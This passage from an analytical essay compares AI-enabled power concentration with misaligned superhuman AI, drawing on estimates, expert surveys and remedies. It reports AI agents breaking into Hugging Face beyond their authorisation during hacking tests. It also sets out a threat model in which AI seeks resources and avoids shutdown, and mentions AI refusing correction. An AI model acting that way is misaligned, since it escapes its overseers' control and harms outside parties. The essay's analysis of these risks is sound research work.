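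A leader who wants to seize power can try to remove any of these remedies first. Forethought concedes this but thinks they would still help. Some, such as the terms of a company's contract, cannot be removed without other people's consent. And many leaders may be opportunists who would not dismantle a safeguard to stage a coup, but would take power if they already had an obedient army.

The argument about opportunists is persuasive, but the one about consent is less so. Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general took effect even though a judge found it unlawful, and the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic over its contract terms. A safeguard that other people can defend still depends on them defending it while the leader needs them.

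### An estimate from November 2026

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

Those conditions make a large difference. Suppose someone thought superintelligence was 60% likely this century and gave even odds that developers would then be able to control it. They would put the chance of both at 30%, and the chance of reaching this outcome by this path at 0.30 × 0.23, or about 7%. But the estimate leaves out everything short of rule by a couple of dozen people, such as a junta using AI to take over one medium-sized country.

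Most of the risk in the estimate involves a head of government. In the two scenarios that contribute most, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percentage points. They would have to overcome their own government, which can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

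The total depends heavily on judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and says the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into steps can expose a bad assumption, but it can't supply data that nobody has, and small changes to the probability of each step can change the total a lot. If a takeover needed four things to happen, each with a probability of 70% given the ones before, the chance of all four would be 24%. At 60% each it would be 13%, and at 80% it would be 41%. Few people could say with confidence which of those three figures is right for an event that has never happened.

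The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, because readers can check the reason behind it. Governments have courts, police and armies, which companies lack. The Pentagon dispute showed how much trouble a government can make for a company that defies it. If a president and a leading developer worked together, neither would have a reason to block the other.

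## How the risk compares with misaligned superhuman AI

The November estimate of extreme power concentration was based on the assumption that AI does what the people controlling it intend. Many researchers worry more that developers may build AI more capable than any person, and that nobody will control it. Some measures against one danger make the other worse, so governments and companies need some idea of how the two dangers compare.

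### Where the two arguments part

The argument about power concentration runs:

1. AI can do work for which rulers and executives have needed many willing people.
2. A few people decide what the AI does.
3. The AI obeys them.
4. Courts, voters, rivals and staff fail to stop them from using it to gain or entrench power.

The argument about misaligned superhuman AI runs:

1. Developers build AI that exceeds the ablest people across nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research.
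2. Its aims differ from the ones they intended.
3. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help it achieve those aims, so it tries to do both.
4. People fail to notice or stop it in time.

The arguments for both risks assume capable AI and failed safeguards, but power concentration involves AI that obeys a few people, while misaligned AI obeys nobody. Power concentration can also begin with much simpler technology, such as the Robodebt program, which only had to match records and divide.

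Neither argument requires a hostile machine. For example, an AI agent tasked with keeping a factory running has some reason to prevent people from switching it off. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this doesn't mean every capable system will seek power or resist people who intervene.

| | Power concentration | Misaligned superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
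| Likelihood | Mild forms are already happening; the extreme form is disputed | Disputed |
| Timing | Can begin with today's AI | Needs AI that nobody has built yet |
| Severity | Up to lasting tyranny or mass killing | Up to human extinction |
| Reversibility | Possible while rivals or essential supporters remain | Unlikely once people have lost control |
| Evidence | Court records, contracts and statistics for the mild forms | Experiments and incidents for some of the steps |
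| Neglect | Very few specialists | A larger field, with teams at the leading AI companies |

In the table, the case for worrying about power concentration is stronger on timing and evidence, but partly because the table combines mild and extreme forms of it. The Chinese data show that face recognition helped police prevent protests. They provide little evidence on whether 25 people could one day rule the world. That possibility depends on superhuman AI, as the argument about misalignment does.

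If superhuman AI arrives, progress in making it obey its developers can raise the risk that a small group uses it to take control. Suppose developers have a 50% chance of making it obey them, and a small group would take control in 23% of the cases where it obeys. The chance of rule by a small group is then 0.5 × 0.23, or 11.5%. If better research raises the chance of obedience to 80%, the chance of disobedient AI falls from 50% to 20%, but the chance of rule by a small group rises to 18.4%. On these figures the research is well worth doing, but a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the people who control the AI.

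*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues that some problems have to be solved before superhuman AI arrives, rather than left for aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the aims people intend, to solve for us. One example is an agreement to share power, because whoever already controls the only superhuman AI would have little reason to sign one.

### Losing influence without a plotter

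People could also lose their influence without any human or AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people steer the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because all three need people to function. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%. Businesses serve consumers because consumers have money, which most of them earn by doing work that somebody needs.

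AI could undo this in steps:

1. Companies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that keep people in charge.
2. Employers and young people stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes replacement easier.
3. A smaller share of income goes to workers, so businesses have less reason to serve them.
4. Companies that profit from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
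5. Governments that live on taxes from those companies have less reason to listen to citizens.

Suppose one bank has a loan officer check every application, which takes a day, while its rival lets AI decide in seconds and charges less. Customers move to the rival, and the first bank drops its loan officers to survive. Nobody set out to remove people from lending, and each customer made a sensible choice.

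In the milder of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on shares or public payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

Gradual disempowerment differs from power concentration because the owners of AI systems may lose control too. If an AI-run company makes a million decisions an hour, its chief executive cannot follow them and may have less power than the title suggests. Gradual disempowerment also differs from the usual argument about misalignment, because it could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems would not be enough, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

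Gradual loss of control is also an awkward case for accountability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than a single event. That leaves no good answer to Bovens's first question, which is who must give an account. A court that can order a minister to stop a scheme has no similar way to make an economy need people.

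The argument relies heavily on uninterrupted technological progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies as an assumption that these gradual scenarios share. Mass unemployment might lead to bans, strikes or a fall in demand that makes new data centres unprofitable. Competition also can't force companies to automate where the law forbids it. A regulator that required every bank to keep loan officers would remove the advantage of dropping them, at least within one country.

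Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their wealth to prevent such rules. The companies might not always succeed, since candidates in the 2026 midterms gained votes by opposing the industry. But the argument is about what happens when voters no longer have jobs or pay taxes that the government needs, and in 2026 they still did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not authorised the attack. In its lawsuit, California blames the attack on poor supervision of the tests.

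These agents were not superhuman, but they went beyond their authority and harmed an outside company. People can therefore lose control of AI that is much weaker than the AI in the usual argument about misalignment.

The attack doesn't show that AI will try to take over. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to their assigned task. The break-in isn't evidence that they were pursuing lasting power, had plans for what to do afterwards, or could have withstood a determined attempt to stop them.

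Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't establish the others. The attack is strong evidence that a developer can fail to keep its agents within the limits it set, but weak evidence about what a superhuman system would want. It also suggests that anyone who hopes to rule through AI might fail to control it, because OpenAI's agents left the test when OpenAI presumably wanted them to stay inside it.

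### Whether superhuman AI is the wrong focus

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think superhuman AI gets too much attention in the debate. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because organisations had to learn how to use them. A model may improve quickly in the laboratory, but hospitals, banks and governments adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This slow adoption leaves time to notice and correct problems.

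Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people are powerful today mainly because of their tools and institutions, and that AI will be another tool people can use. They expect people to control AI through familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may access. They regard catastrophic misalignment as highly speculative, and argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and the decline of democracy matter more.

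Slow adoption is a better reason to doubt a sudden AI takeover than to doubt power concentration, because a ruler can speed adoption up. A president can order agencies to adopt AI quickly even if hospitals adopt it slowly. At Veterans Affairs, Sahil Lavingia had a working tool for selecting contracts on his second day, and the department's usual caution did not delay him.

The Hugging Face attack also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misalignment. The agents were still inside OpenAI's testing programme, so the harm didn't depend on any customer adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure and that the remedy is better monitoring. The main disagreement is whether such failures will stay small enough to learn from. Aviation became safe partly because people investigated crashes, but nobody could investigate an AI failure that killed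 everyone.

People can act on power concentration without settling this, because most of the harms in earlier cases came from normal technology in their sense. The answer matters more for deciding how much to spend on problems that only superhuman AI would create.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

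The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

| | Power centralisation | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
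| Experts who claimed relevant knowledge | 80 | 125 |
| Chance of catastrophe without new measures | 18% | about 17% |
| Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures | 11% | 9% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5. The top three risks all scored 3.49, so the exact rank matters little. When the whole panel chose up to three main concerns each, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Misalignment was not in the top five.

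So these experts took power concentration at least as seriously as misalignment. But the study defined the risks differently from the two arguments compared here. "Power centralization" included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm to something like democracy. One expert pointed to the ten largest companies' 38% share of the S&P 500. An expert who expected a monopoly to cause huge financial losses could have given the same answer as one who expected a dictatorship.

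The study also counted some of the danger from misaligned AI in its category for dangerous capabilities, which included harm that misaligned systems might cause through abilities such as deception and weapons design. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from that category without new measures, the highest figure Saeri and colleagues list among the most severe risks.

The study also can't test the claim that misalignment is worse because it could end in extinction. Its top level includes both a million deaths and the death of everyone. The study acknowledges this kind of problem, noting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

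The averages don't show how sharply experts disagreed about the worst outcomes, particularly for misalignment and power centralisation, where there is no record of past cases to show how often such outcomes happen. Some experts thought misalignment implausible because current AI has no goals of its own. Others thought it was unlikely but would quickly become catastrophic if it happened. They all answered before the Hugging Face attack, which might have changed some of their minds.

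The percentages are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and earlier research found that specialists give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with good forecasting records do. That affects the estimates for all the risks, so the comparison between them is somewhat more reliable than the percentages, though 18% and 17% are too close to rank.

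### Severity and the way back

The case for putting misalignment first is that it could cause human extinction, which is permanent, whereas people can recover from a tyranny even after a century.

The claim that AI could cause human extinction needs its own argument, though, because people could lose control of an AI system without everyone dying. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live all over the world in different circumstances, so any such argument has to explain why nobody could intervene, adapt or survive. A common answer is that a superhuman AI might take over land and energy that people need, as people have done to other species. This answer is coherent, but it requires an AI far more capable than one that takes down a power grid.

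The claim that a tyranny would be permanent also needs its own argument. Dictatorships have ended when their guards changed sides, foreign armies defeated them, or the ruler died without a capable heir. AI could prevent some of these endings. Automated guards don't change sides unless someone reprograms them, and AI systems could keep following a ruler's instructions after the ruler dies. Foreign rivals are harder to remove, so a tyranny in one country is much less likely to be permanent than a worldwide one.

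Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's coup report, considers AI-enabled coups about as important as an AI takeover and much more neglected. 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover first, but also lists power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. It knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce AI-driven power concentration, but it still advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because a badly executed plan could backfire.

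A simple calculation shows how little it takes to reverse a ranking. All the numbers in this table are invented, with a loss of 100 standing for extinction:

| | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI causes extinction | 3% | 100 | 3 |
| Power concentration, if very harmful | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| Power concentration, if less harmful | 10% | 20 | 2 |

Power concentration is the greater of the two risks only if its loss is above 30. I doubt anyone could defend an estimate precise enough to settle the ranking, because the loss depends on who takes power and what they do with it. Rulers who shared their wealth might leave most people materially better off than today. Others might kill people they no longer needed, or cause so much suffering that extinction would be less bad.

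The answer also depends on whether we count only people now alive or future generations too. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, whereas most of them might survive a tyranny. If future generations count, the length of the tyranny becomes decisive, and one that lasted thousands of years could be nearly as bad as extinction.

Where an extra researcher should work depends on both the total harm each problem could do and how many people already study it. If hundreds of people study one problem and a few dozen study the other, a newcomer may achieve more on the less studied one. This is Davidson's argument from neglect, and it holds only if there is useful work for the newcomer to do.

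### Remedies that help with one risk and worsen the other

Several proposals for making superhuman AI safer would put fewer people in charge of it:

| Measure | Effect on misalignment risk | Effect on power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| One central AI project | Ends the race at home and leaves more time for testing | Gives one leadership the strongest AI |
| Restricted access | Leaves fewer people able to misuse or lose control of dangerous systems | Gives an advantage to those with access |
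| Coordinated slowdown | Gives researchers time to find faults | Gives institutions time, but may protect the current leaders |
| Outside audits and disclosure | Can reveal unintended aims | Can reveal planted loyalties and abuse |
| Whistleblower protection | Brings skipped safety tests to light | Brings executives' misconduct to light |

When three AI companies are racing, each may skip a test because the other two might not wait. A single central project could take the time to run the test, at least if no foreign rival was close. But its director would have no domestic competitor, and staff who resigned couldn't do the same work anywhere else in the country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends almost the opposite, with data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries and many parties able to use the best AI.

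A project that several governments run jointly might get some of both benefits. Each government could inspect the work, and major decisions could need the consent of several. Sharing control would slow the project and make it easier to infiltrate, and governments that distrust one another might refuse to join.

A slowdown in AI development would give institutions more time to restrain people as well as machines, though its effect would depend on its terms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century of change happens in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Courts would also struggle to keep up. Australia took five years to stop Robodebt, and with change ten times faster, the same delay would span 50 years' worth of technological change.

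But someone has to enforce a slowdown. If only today's leading developers may train the largest models, the rule protects them from new competitors. If inspectors can shut down any data centre, whoever directs them gains a lot of power. A government that acted on the employees' July call for caution would have to solve these problems.

Audits avoid most of the conflict, as long as the findings also reach someone outside the company. An auditor can look for hidden aims in the same places in a model, whether those aims came from a training accident or from an executive.

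The hardest conflict is over how obedient AI should be. If AI always follows its operators' instructions, they can correct its mistakes, but a usurper who gains control of it can also order it to arrest the opposition. An AI that judges for itself which orders are legitimate may refuse the usurper, but it may also refuse someone who is rightly trying to fix it.

A partial solution is to build AI that refuses to help with abuses of power but doesn't resist when people switch it off or retrain it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes roughly this approach. A usurper who controlled training could still remove the refusals, but that would take time and skilled staff, some of whom might object.

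Power concentration can also increase the danger from misaligned AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing AI may worsen other threats to humanity. A government that has silenced scientists and reporters, for example, is less likely to hear that its AI is behaving strangely.

I am not convinced that a human takeover would make AI safer by letting a single ruler end the race. A ruler who had seized one country would still face foreign rivals. He would also have had to give AI enormous power with few people to supervise it, because most of those he could ask would oppose him. That would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take control itself.

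### Fear of misalignment as a deterrent

Anyone who plans to seize power with AI has to trust it to obey them. A general who replaces his officers with AI might find that it ignores his orders, and he would no longer have the officers to fall back on. On this reasoning, fear of misalignment deters would-be usurpers, and every well-publicised incident like the Hugging Face attack makes a coup look less attractive.

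The claim is plausible for a cautious person who is already powerful and has much to lose, but less so for someone who would attempt a coup. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010. About half failed, often with severe consequences for the plotters. If a roughly 50% chance of failure did not stop them, a modest chance that the software would fail to follow instructions might not either. A leader who expects a rival to seize power first may accept an even larger risk.

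The deterrent also does nothing against milder abuses. A mayor who uses AI to find minor violations by his opponents' donors doesn't need to worry that it will overthrow him. The deterrent also weakens as AI becomes more reliable, which is what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. This is a reason to have other safeguards in place before the deterrent disappears, but a poor reason to keep AI unreliable, since ordinary users would suffer from its faults too.

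### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes the critics' view. Some critics add that the warnings suit AI companies, because a company that talks about extinction may face fewer questions about biased software.

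*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

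Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest study, where people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

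This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But the participants saw a handful of headlines once, and they could rate every risk as serious, whereas a legislature has limited days in session and a foundation that funds one project has less money for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

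Talk of extinction may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that try to influence public opinion or policy on AI, so they have a practical interest in the answer and may prefer a particular one.

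The definition of catastrophic risk in New York's RAISE Act leaves out surveillance. That fits the critics' complaint that worrying about extinction distracts legislators from other harms, but it doesn't prove it. Without that worry, the legislators might have passed a law on surveillance, or no law at all.
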